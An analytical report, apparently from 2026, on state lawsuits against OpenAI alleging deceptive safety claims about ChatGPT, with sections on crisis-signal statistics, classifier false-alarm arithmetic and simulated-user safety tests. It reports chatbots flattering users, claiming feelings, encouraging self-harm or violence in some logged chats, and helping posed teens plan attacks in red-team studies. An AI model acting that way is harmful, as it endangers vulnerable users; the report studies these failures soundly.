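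The Texas suit, like the eight complaints of 14 October, offers little independent support, because Texas seems to have borrowed from Florida. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) quotes a press release from the Texas attorney general that lists the same harms as Florida's complaint, in the same order and nearly the same words. Ashley Keller, a private lawyer, represents both states.

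Some of the people behind the suits also have something to gain. When Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, sued, he was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company makes a competing chatbot. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring a private firm for the state's OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, which normally means the lawyers are paid only if the state recovers money. These interests don't make the allegations false, and officials from both parties have sued. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, is a Democrat, and her office's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, also centres on deception.

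Florida brings ten counts, four of them under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer protection law. The others are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms the health or safety of a whole community. One of the consumer counts argues that breaking the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act is an unfair practice under state law. The federal act requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, and Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its children under 13 use ChatGPT.

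That distinction helped determine which court would hear the case. Florida wrote in its complaint that it was making no federal claims, and in September a federal judge returned the suit to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states that sued on 14 October say OpenAI's false appearance of safety came partly from its nonprofit origins, its unmet promise of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. Montana's suit adds claims under the state's privacy law, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision.

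### What OpenAI told parents and users

News From The States reports that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's page on parental controls. The first numbered paragraph, directly below, consists of two words: "Not so." These are some of the statements the state attacks:

| Statement | Where it appeared | What Florida says contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | ChatGPT's page for parents | Parents have to link accounts before they can receive any alerts |
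| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | OpenAI's LinkedIn page | Self-harm and addiction among teenagers; no age check in the free version |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI's website | Rushed testing of GPT-4o; safety teams that the company dissolved |
| A "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Altman, promoting GPT-5 | Invented court cases, wrong tax advice and errors about the news |

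The state's summary of the evidence is not always reliable. The state says ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in Adam Raine's discussions of suicide, but his parents' own complaint describes refusals that he got around. Judges and jurors can check such claims against the chat log, and an error like this could damage the state's credibility on better-supported points.

### How a deception claim works

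Under the Florida law, a statement or omission is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The LinkedIn post illustrates the argument.

1. **The statement.** OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default." The post was still online when Florida sued. A parent could take "by default" to mean that a child is protected without anyone changing a setting.
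2. **What OpenAI knew.** By then it had written that sycophantic answers could affect mental health and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It also knew that parents would get no alerts unless they and their child had linked their accounts.
3. **The likely effect.** A mother reads the post and lets her 14-year-old use ChatGPT alone for hours at a time, or pays for a subscription. She might have decided otherwise if the post had mentioned the weakness in long conversations.

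The state can win this claim without proving that anyone died or what caused a death. A company that advertises a smoke alarm as reliable, knowing from its own tests that the alarm often fails, has misled its customers even if none of their houses has burned down. The claim depends on what a reasonable buyer would have understood, so evidence about one teenager's illness or family life is mostly irrelevant.

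For example, Florida cites, as one of its medical examples, a study in which people who used an AI chatbot to identify an illness were wrong about as often as people who tried without one. The study could help prove that an advertisement misled people if the advertisement led them to expect better medical judgement than they had on their own, even though the study does not show that chatbots made anyone sicker.

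OpenAI could respond to the argument about teenagers by saying that "helps keep teens safe" is a cautious phrase, since a seat belt helps keep people safe even though some of them die in crashes. Advertisers also have some freedom to make vague, favourable claims that no reasonable person would treat as a guarantee. "Built with safety in mind" is even vaguer, so it is a weaker basis for a lawsuit than the LinkedIn post.

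Timing may be a bigger problem for Florida. Most of its examples of harm involve GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025. The page for parents dates from September 2025 or later, because it describes parental controls that OpenAI introduced that month. By the time the state sued, the company had also released several newer models. To show that a statement was false in 2026, Florida needs evidence about ChatGPT in 2026. It can use the older record to show that OpenAI had reason to be careful about what it promised.

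OpenAI can also point out that it published many of its own warnings. Florida quotes the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, an earlier model, in which OpenAI said the model might give "advice on committing crimes." The report is evidence that OpenAI knew of this risk, but also that it disclosed it. The state's best reply is that parents read advertisements, not technical reports, so a warning in a report does little to correct a reassuring advertisement.

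The complaint also includes claims that are harder to prove. Florida alleges in its negligence and two product liability counts that OpenAI's conduct was a proximate cause of harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. For fraud, the state alleges that consumers relied on what OpenAI told them. Florida could lose on all of these claims and still win penalties and an order about advertising.

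### What the states want

Florida is asking for a permanent ban on misleading claims about ChatGPT's risks, limits on collecting data from children under 13, damages, and up to $10,000 for each willful violation of the consumer law. Willful violations include those in which a company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. Counting one violation for each of a million users would bring the maximum to $10 billion, while counting each advertisement once might produce a sum that is insignificant for OpenAI.

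*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state went much further, asking for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Texas also wants OpenAI to block minors, and wants a court-appointed evaluator to approve any new model. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states are seeking penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict AI models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

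These broader requests are hard to justify with a deception claim. If an advertisement misleads parents, a court can order the company to correct it or to add the protection it promised. Stopping work on future models would not make the advertisement more accurate. The states may have a better basis for such orders in their claims about unfair or dangerous conduct, but those claims would need more proof.

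### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors. In a statement quoted in the Platformer newsletter's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company said "no system can be perfect" and promised to keep adding safeguards. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders, and model protections that depend on a user's age. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company."

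Safeguards that OpenAI added in late 2025 and 2026 may make its current statements true, and they weaken the case for an urgent court order. But they can't show that what it told parents in 2024 was accurate. OpenAI also admits that no system is perfect, but the LinkedIn slogan has no such qualification.

More states may sue. In June, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Platformer reports that 42 states are involved in the investigation, led by New York.

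### The comparison with Meta

The states recently succeeded with similar claims against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, 42 attorneys general accused the company of designing its products to be addictive to children. Meta settled in August 2026 and could pay up to $18 billion. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, presents the October suits as extending that campaign from social media to AI.

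Meta's settlement is little evidence of whether OpenAI deceived anyone. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and no court had to decide what the states would need to prove in a case about a chatbot. The amount Meta agreed to pay is stated as "up to" a figure, so the final amount could be lower.

New Mexico's separate case against Meta is a closer comparison, because a jury decided it. The state argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children while knowing they were not. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and in August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million. The verdict shows that jurors can accept the argument the states are now making about ChatGPT, but it came from one jury and concerned a different company's statements.

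The products also differ. The complaints about Meta were largely about how it kept children looking at material other people had posted, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. This could make it easier to blame OpenAI for a harmful message, and could also give the company a different free speech defence from Meta's.

The states suing Meta also had better documents than Florida did. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked Meta's internal research on teenagers in 2021, two years before the states sued. Florida had to build most of its case from journalism and OpenAI's public posts. It lacks a dated internal document, such as a test result or a memo, showing that OpenAI's staff knew a particular claim about teenagers was false when the company made it. The states suing OpenAI can now demand such records, if they exist, through the exchange of evidence before trial.

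## How common warning signs are and how well they predict harm

OpenAI published internal estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, posted on 27 October 2025. The company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent," and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

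These are small shares of a very large number of users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion active users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

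| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The last column treats 1.2 billion as a weekly count and assumes the rates from October 2025 still hold. They may not, because OpenAI has released new models since then and the audience has changed. OpenAI also warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these.

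### How OpenAI measured the signs

OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of worrying conversation and asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions. It then estimated how often such conversations occur in ChatGPT's real traffic. In its post, OpenAI calls this an "initial analysis" and gives no sample size, margin of error or error rate.

OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. When the signs are this rare, modest errors can change the total a great deal. Suppose 0.10% of users were planning suicide, and the system found 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of all users. It would flag the same share if 0.25% were planning suicide and it found 60% of them with no false alarms. Unless OpenAI corrected for such errors, its 0.15% figure could therefore mean either 1.2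 million or 3 million people in an audience of 1.2 billion.

The definitions behind these figures matter as much as the errors in them. OpenAI's figure for users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company also reported that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a user writes that his family would be better off without him, the message might count towards the second figure, but he might not count towards the first.

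Neither figure shows that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because suicide plans were already common before it existed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 3.8 million American adults, about 1.5%, made a suicide plan in 2022, and OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT until the end of November that year. This yearly rate for one country isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly rate for users worldwide.

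In October 2025, OpenAI published a post estimating how common suicidal conversations are on ChatGPT, so it can no longer say they were too rare to notice or too hard to find. The post does not show when the company began counting them.

### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, adds some detail about what happened in such conversations, which OpenAI's percentages lack. It analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

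The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient." They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash model apply the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. They also coded 560 messages themselves. Gemini's coding matched that of the majority of the human raters 78% of the time, though agreement was very poor for a few codes.

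The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. One of the most common forms was restating what the user had said to show understanding, which counsellors also do, so the figure sounds worse than it is. More tellingly, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. In about 21%, they implied that they had feelings or were conscious. The users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their own messages.

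After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Plaintiffs could cite this as evidence that affection keeps people talking, but it could also be that people who are already deeply involved both write romantic messages and talk for longer. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too.

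Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed the user to help after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after about 10%. The logs contain both the kind of referral that OpenAI emphasises in the Raine case and the kind of failure that Raine's parents emphasise.

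The researchers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages marked for violence. The chatbots discouraged violence after about 17% of these. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 33% in a chart and 17% in the text. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he bring her back first and then, if he still wanted revenge, take revenge with her beside him. These 82 messages from at most 19 people are too few for a reliable rate, since one very troubled user could have written many of them.

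The study doesn't measure how common such spirals are. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed, found many of them through a support group, and left out logs without signs of delusion. Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, helped the team find participants, so the sample isn't fully separate from the litigation. OpenAI supported the work with a gift and free use of its models.

Estimates of how common suicidal messages are depend heavily on the method. The 69 suicidal messages make up about 0.02% of the logs, or less than 0.04% of the users' own messages if users wrote half of the total. OpenAI reported 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole. Since people who had been through a severe crisis are unlikely to express suicidal thoughts less often than the average user, the lower figure probably arose because Moore and colleagues set a stricter standard and many of their participants spent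 thousands of messages on subjects such as faster-than-light travel.

### A worked example of false alarms

Gemini's results also show how hard it is to detect violent intent. Almost four in ten of its violence flags were wrong, even though the users were a small group in obvious trouble. A classifier for all ChatGPT users has to work on a population where hardly anyone is planning an attack.

The base rate of something is how common it is in a population. A test's positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Planning an attack is presumably much rarer than that.

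The following example uses assumptions, not measurements of OpenAI's system:

- ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users.
- One user in a million is planning an attack, which makes 1,200 people.
- The classifier flags 99% of the planners.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.
- A reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged user and works 40 hours a week.

The classifier would correctly flag about 1,190 planners and wrongly flag about 1.2 million other people:

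Positive predictive value = 1,188 ÷ (1,188 + 1,199,999) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be planning an attack, even with a classifier far more accurate than anyone should expect. Reading all the flags would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of about 5,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's team reportedly has no more than 60 people.

Now suppose that the reviewers pass on 95% of the real planners and wrongly pass on 1% of the others.

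| Stage | Planners | Other people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,188 | About 1.2 million | 0.1% |
| Passed on by a reviewer | 1,129 | About 12,000 | 9% |

Human review makes the result almost 90 times better, but about ten of every eleven people the reviewers passed on would still be harmless. Reporting everyone they passed on would mean about 13,000 referrals a week, or 170,000 in three months. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so its staff must be far more selective than these hypothetical reviewers or have far fewer flags to read.

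The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless users instead of 0.1%, the first-stage value would rise to about 1% and the work would need about 500 reviewers. Catching 100% of the planners instead of 99% would hardly change either number. Reducing false alarms would probably mean missing more attackers.

The example also simplifies what counts as a mistake. Some of the 1.2 million people wrongly flagged would be novelists or students writing essays, but others would be frightened, furious or suicidal, and might need help even though they are not planning to attack anyone.

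### Predicting suicide

*Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from the previous 50 years. It found that the factors researchers had used, such as depression or an earlier attempt, predicted later suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time.

Computer models that combine many factors do better at ranking people by risk. But in most of the models reviewed in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019), 1% or less of the people flagged as high-risk died by suicide. This is probably because suicide is rare even among people who plan it. In the United States in 2022, about 3.8 million adults made a suicide plan and about 49,000 people died by suicide, so at least 76 of every 77 adults who made a plan did not die by suicide that year.

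Most of this research used medical records, questionnaires and interviews. A chat log may contain more specific evidence, such as a message saying the user will act tonight. Such messages could predict an attempt much better than a diagnosis does, but testing that requires knowing what happened to the people who wrote them. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harmful events with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported any harm. These cases are needed because records of deaths alone can't show how many people sent similar messages and lived.

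A low predictive value also doesn't justify doing nothing. Someone with a suicide plan is suffering and needs help whether or not the plan would have ended in death. Offering a hotline number or a gentler answer does little harm if the classifier is wrong. Refusing to help with a suicide plan, as the Raines say ChatGPT should have done, doesn't require predicting a death.

### School attackers who tell others

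*The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil et al., 2002), written for the US Secret Service and Department of Education, covers 37 attacks on American schools between 1974 and 2000. In 81% of them, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning an attack. That person was nearly always a friend, classmate or sibling. Few attackers had threatened their targets directly.

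Although attackers often talk about their plans beforehand, it doesn't follow that people who talk about attacks usually carry them out. *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell et al., 2004) followed 188 threats by students in 35 Virginia schools. School staff resolved 70% of them as "transient," meaning that the student was joking or angry and had no lasting intention to hurt anyone. As far as the principals knew, no student carried out a threat. Threats may still predict harm, because school attacks are so rare that a group of 188 students would probably include no attacker even if making a threat raised the risk a hundredfold.

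Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, the Virginia staff could ask the student what he meant, talk to his parents and find out whether he had a gun. Threat assessment relies largely on gathering such facts rather than guessing from the words alone. OpenAI can read further back in a user's chats, but it can't search the user's home. When a case is serious but uncertain, a referral may be the only way to learn whether the threat is real.

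People who would once have told a classmate about their plan may now tell ChatGPT. A classmate who reports a friend usually knows something about him, but a reviewer may know only what the account holder has typed.

### The costs of reporting too many people

In DeLand, Florida, a 13-year-old boy used a school computer to ask ChatGPT "how to kill my friend in the middle of class." Monitoring software from the company Gaggle alerted the school, and police soon questioned him. He said he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. Officers arrested him and booked him into the county jail, according to Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say*.

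The case shows what can happen when a message reaches the police quickly and with little context, though it is not evidence about OpenAI's reviewers, because OpenAI did not report the boy. The software correctly identified what he had typed, and an adult had good reason to speak to him that day. The greater harm came from the arrest. If he was telling the truth, a conversation with him and his parents might have been enough.

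Many of Gaggle's alerts turn out to be false alarms, according to the Associated Press, as cited by Gizmodo. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the AP that the software had "routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives." Gaggle argues that children using school technology should not expect privacy. That argument is much weaker for an adult writing about a divorce or an illness on a personal account at home.

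Police visits can also be dangerous for people in a mental health crisis. *The Washington Post*'s *Fatal Force* database recorded signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people US police had shot dead since 2015. Most visits end without injury, but in the worked example the police would receive about 12,000 mistaken reports a week.

Stricter reporting would lead some users to confide less. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT, might have told no one if she had expected a report to the police. Confiding less in a chatbot isn't always harmful if the user turns to a person instead. Stricter reporting could also drive away the people OpenAI most wants to find, since someone planning an attack has a strong reason to switch to another chatbot or say nothing.

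These drawbacks are good reasons to match the response to the strength of the evidence. OpenAI's policy already does this to some extent. When a teenager seems to be in acute distress, OpenAI may notify a parent instead of the police, without sharing the conversation. In April 2026 it also planned to let adults name a trusted contact who could receive an alert. However, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found failures in the parental alerts.

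Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes an even milder response in OpenAI's October 2026 plans. ChatGPT is supposed to become more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. A novelist flagged by mistake would then get less detail about a weapon, but no visit from the police. Moore and colleagues suggest that crisis workers could read flagged chats and join the conversation. That would help some people whom a hotline number doesn't help, but it would need many trained workers and would still let a stranger into a private chat.

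### Why Tumbler Ridge was not an ordinary flag

The worked example is a strong argument against reporting every flagged chat to the police, but a much weaker one for OpenAI's decision not to report Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff had already read her chats and banned her, and the plaintiffs say specialists recommended telling the police.

Even when very few people are planning an attack, a further review by specialists can produce warnings that are right more often than not. In the example, 9% of the people whom the first reviewers pass on are planning an attack. Suppose that specialists then examine those cases and recommend reporting 90% of the real planners and 5% of the others. They would recommend reporting about 1,016 planners and 600 harmless people, so about 63% of their recommendations would be right. These inputs are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the specialists don't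 simply repeat the first reviewers' mistakes. Both groups might, for example, mistake someone who writes convincing violent fiction for a real planner.

OpenAI can reply that its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. It can also point out that even a correct recommendation would often concern someone who was planning an attack but would have given up the idea. In June 2025, Van Rootselaar's case may also have looked much like others that staff had debated and that led to no violence.

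The number of such cases matters a great deal. If staff seriously considered reporting a dozen users that summer, telling the police about all of them would have been a small burden, even if eleven were harmless. If they considered thousands, OpenAI would have had a better reason to hold back, but also a clearer sign that it needed more people to investigate them.

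## Tests of how ChatGPT responds to users at risk

In simulated-user tests, researchers or their software pose as users at risk and score the chatbot's answers. Unlike the chat logs in the lawsuits, these tests can help show how ChatGPT usually answers people at risk and whether OpenAI has since fixed the failures in those logs.

### How a simulated-user test works

Testers often start by inventing a persona with an age, a history and a problem. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026, testers from Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy group, invented a 14-year-old girl whose mother has died and whose father is abusive. They opened accounts for teenagers like her, sent messages she might write, and recorded ChatGPT's answers.

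In a single-turn test, every message starts a new chat, so the model answers each question without any earlier context. In a multi-turn test, the tester continues the same chat for minutes or hours, and each answer depends on everything earlier in it.

Chance also affects the results. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in 20, a tester who asked three times would have an 86% chance of seeing only safe answers. Careful researchers therefore ask the same question many times. Long conversations are much harder to repeat, because two runs soon go in different directions.

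Somebody then has to decide which answers are good. Clinicians know what helps patients, but they are expensive and don't always agree. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about half the time for two people choosing between two verdicts at random. A second language model can score thousands of answers quickly, but it applies the standard its developers gave it even if that standard is bad.

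### Suicide and self-harm

Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, wrote 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians sorted into five levels of risk. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low- and High-Risk Suicide Questions* (2025).

Euronews (2025) reported that none of the three chatbots directly answered questions in the highest risk group, and that ChatGPT and Claude always responded appropriately to those in the lowest. The problems were with questions between these two groups. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The chatbots also sometimes failed to respond to medium-risk questions, such as a request for advice on helping someone with suicidal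 thoughts. They more readily gave facts about self-harm methods than help to people looking for support.

A direct answer is not always harmful, since some of these facts also appear in public health research. McBain and colleagues asked each of the 30 questions 100 times, which gives precise results for those questions but little evidence about responses to the many other things a suicidal person might type. They published the study in the month OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, so they almost certainly tested an older one.

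*Fake friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a test closer to ordinary use. The group's researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one with mental health problems, one with an eating disorder and one interested in drugs. They worked through 20 prompts in conversations of up to two hours, and got harmful material within minutes of registering.

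The researchers then collected 1,200 answers through OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers use its models. They rated 638 of them, or 53%, as harmful, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the study. The share was highest for answers about eating disorders, at 66%. Almost half of the harmful answers ended with a personalised suggestion for continuing the conversation.

By the centre's own count, nearly half of ChatGPT's answers were not harmful, which contradicts the claim by Imran Ahmed, who runs the centre, that its safeguards were "completely ineffective." The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity before giving detailed help with it, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). Adam Raine's parents describe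 much the same pattern. The centre published its findings almost three weeks before they sued, which makes it less likely that their lawyers created the pattern by quoting selectively.

The 53% figure needs more caution because the API may lack protections that OpenAI adds to the ChatGPT app, and the researchers wrote their prompts to find failures. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), OpenAI replied that it was continuing to work on recognising and handling sensitive situations.

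### Violence

The same centre and CNN published a joint test of ten chatbots in March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They put clues in the prompts, such as racist or misogynist language, so that a chatbot could infer the boys' motives.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the boys out of violence, doing so in 76% of its answers. ChatGPT refused in 37.5% of cases, according to *Chatbots fail teens planning violence, study finds* (2026). The figure comes from a single secondary report, but it fits ASIS International's account, in which ChatGPT is not one of the two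 that usually refused.

All ten chatbots faced the same scenarios, so their responses can be compared directly. If one company can build a chatbot that discourages most would-be attackers, the others can't easily argue that it is impossible. But every persona in the test was planning violence, so the test could not measure how often the safer chatbots also turn away people with legitimate questions about violence, such as novelists and history students.

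*Chatbots fail teens planning violence, study finds* contrasts ChatGPT's result with OpenAI's claim to block 100% of violent content. But in one of OpenAI's own tests, reported in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, its August 2025 model scored 78% on requests involving violent wrongdoing, and its October 2025 model scored 83%. OpenAI therefore knew that the newer model still failed about one in six of these requests. It chose difficult requests for the test, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

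### OpenAI's evaluations of newer models

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and compared the new version with two older models. Clinicians graded the comparison with GPT-4o, and a language model graded the comparison with the 15 August version of GPT-5, according to OpenAI and the online version of its addendum.

| Subject | Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | Acceptable answers in August and October versions of GPT-5, graded by a model |
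|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% fewer (677 answers) | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer (630 answers) | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% fewer (507 answers) | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians' results are good evidence that the October model was safer than GPT-4o, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians and chose the conversations. The results don't show how safe the model was, because a 52% fall in undesired answers could be from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 2%.

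heise online's *ChatGPT* questioned why OpenAI had used different older models for the two comparisons. The choice makes the results hard to combine. On psychosis and delusions, the automated grader failed 73% of the August model's answers and only 8% of the October model's. If the clinicians' results were on the same scale, GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of the time, and OpenAI would have replaced it in August with a model more than five times as bad. It is more likely that the clinicians judged different conversations or applied a different standard.

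OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the model and to define a good answer, so the October model's high scores partly reflect how well it learned them. Someone outside the company would have to check whether the guides describe what helps a person who is losing touch with reality.

Most of the plaintiffs in the delusion cases blame GPT-4o, but the first GPT-5 also handled conversations involving delusions badly, scoring 27% by OpenAI's later standard. Retiring GPT-4o alone would not have solved the problem.

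OpenAI also estimated that, in real conversations, the updated GPT-5 gave about 65% fewer undesired answers on mental health and about 80% fewer on emotional reliance than the August version. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits the model and other new safeguards together with a 65% reduction. These figures come closest to measuring what users experienced, but they depend on OpenAI's software finding the relevant chats, and the company did not publish the starting rates.

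### Longer conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Two months later it said its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations.

Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford reached a much less favourable conclusion in November. They spent four months testing ChatGPT with GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, turning on parental controls where they could, according to Alyson Klein in *Education Week* (2025). The chatbots often gave good answers in short exchanges, but Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that "performance degraded dramatically" in longer ones, where the chatbots missed hints and lost track of the danger.

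Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since the four months probably began before OpenAI's October update. The tests also measured different failures. OpenAI's chart covers people who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm, which is a fairly obvious sign of danger. Common Sense Media's testers dropped hints over many messages, as a teenager might, so a model could do well on OpenAI's test and badly on theirs.

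OpenAI addressed this weakness with safety summaries, which it described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). When a chat contains signs of serious danger, a separate model writes a short factual note that ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later chats. If a user describes a plan to hurt someone and asks a harmless-looking question in a new chat the next day, the note may lead ChatGPT to answer more carefully.

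In OpenAI's internal tests, the updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, the improvements were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again left out the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that the rate of safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

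The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT wary of a harmless user for some time. The notes also may not have helped with someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar, who opened a second account, unless OpenAI could link the two accounts.

### Safeguards added since the first suit

Safety summaries are one of several changes that OpenAI has made or announced since the Raines sued.

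| Safeguard | Date | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Switching sensitive chats to a safer model | By October 2025 | A user of another model shows signs of distress |
| Parental controls and alerts | September 2025 | A parent and teenager have linked their accounts |
| Age prediction | January 2026 | Software estimates that a user is under 18 |
| Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | For all users |
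| Alerts to trusted contacts | Planned in April 2026 | An adult has named a contact and seems to be in danger |
| Safety summaries | May 2026 | Earlier messages contained signs of serious danger |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | A user gives an age of 13 to 17, or software estimates that the user is under 18 |
| New limits on answers about violence | Announced in October 2026 | Anyone asks about past mass attacks; stricter rules for teenagers and after warning signs |

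Removing GPT-4o prevents ChatGPT users from forming new attachments to that model. It also makes the lawsuits harder to study, because outsiders can no longer use the app to check how the model involved in most of the complaints answers a particular message.

A trusted contact could help adults, who have no parent to alert, especially because OpenAI does not normally send self-harm cases to the police. The company said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was keeping these cases private because ChatGPT conversations are personal. But users have to choose a contact in advance, and the most isolated may have nobody to name.

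### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced the new version on 18 August, with "stronger built-in safety protections." It adds protections and settings to ordinary ChatGPT and is not a separate model. It reduces exposure to harmful content and is supposed to avoid romantic language, emotional dependence and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings.

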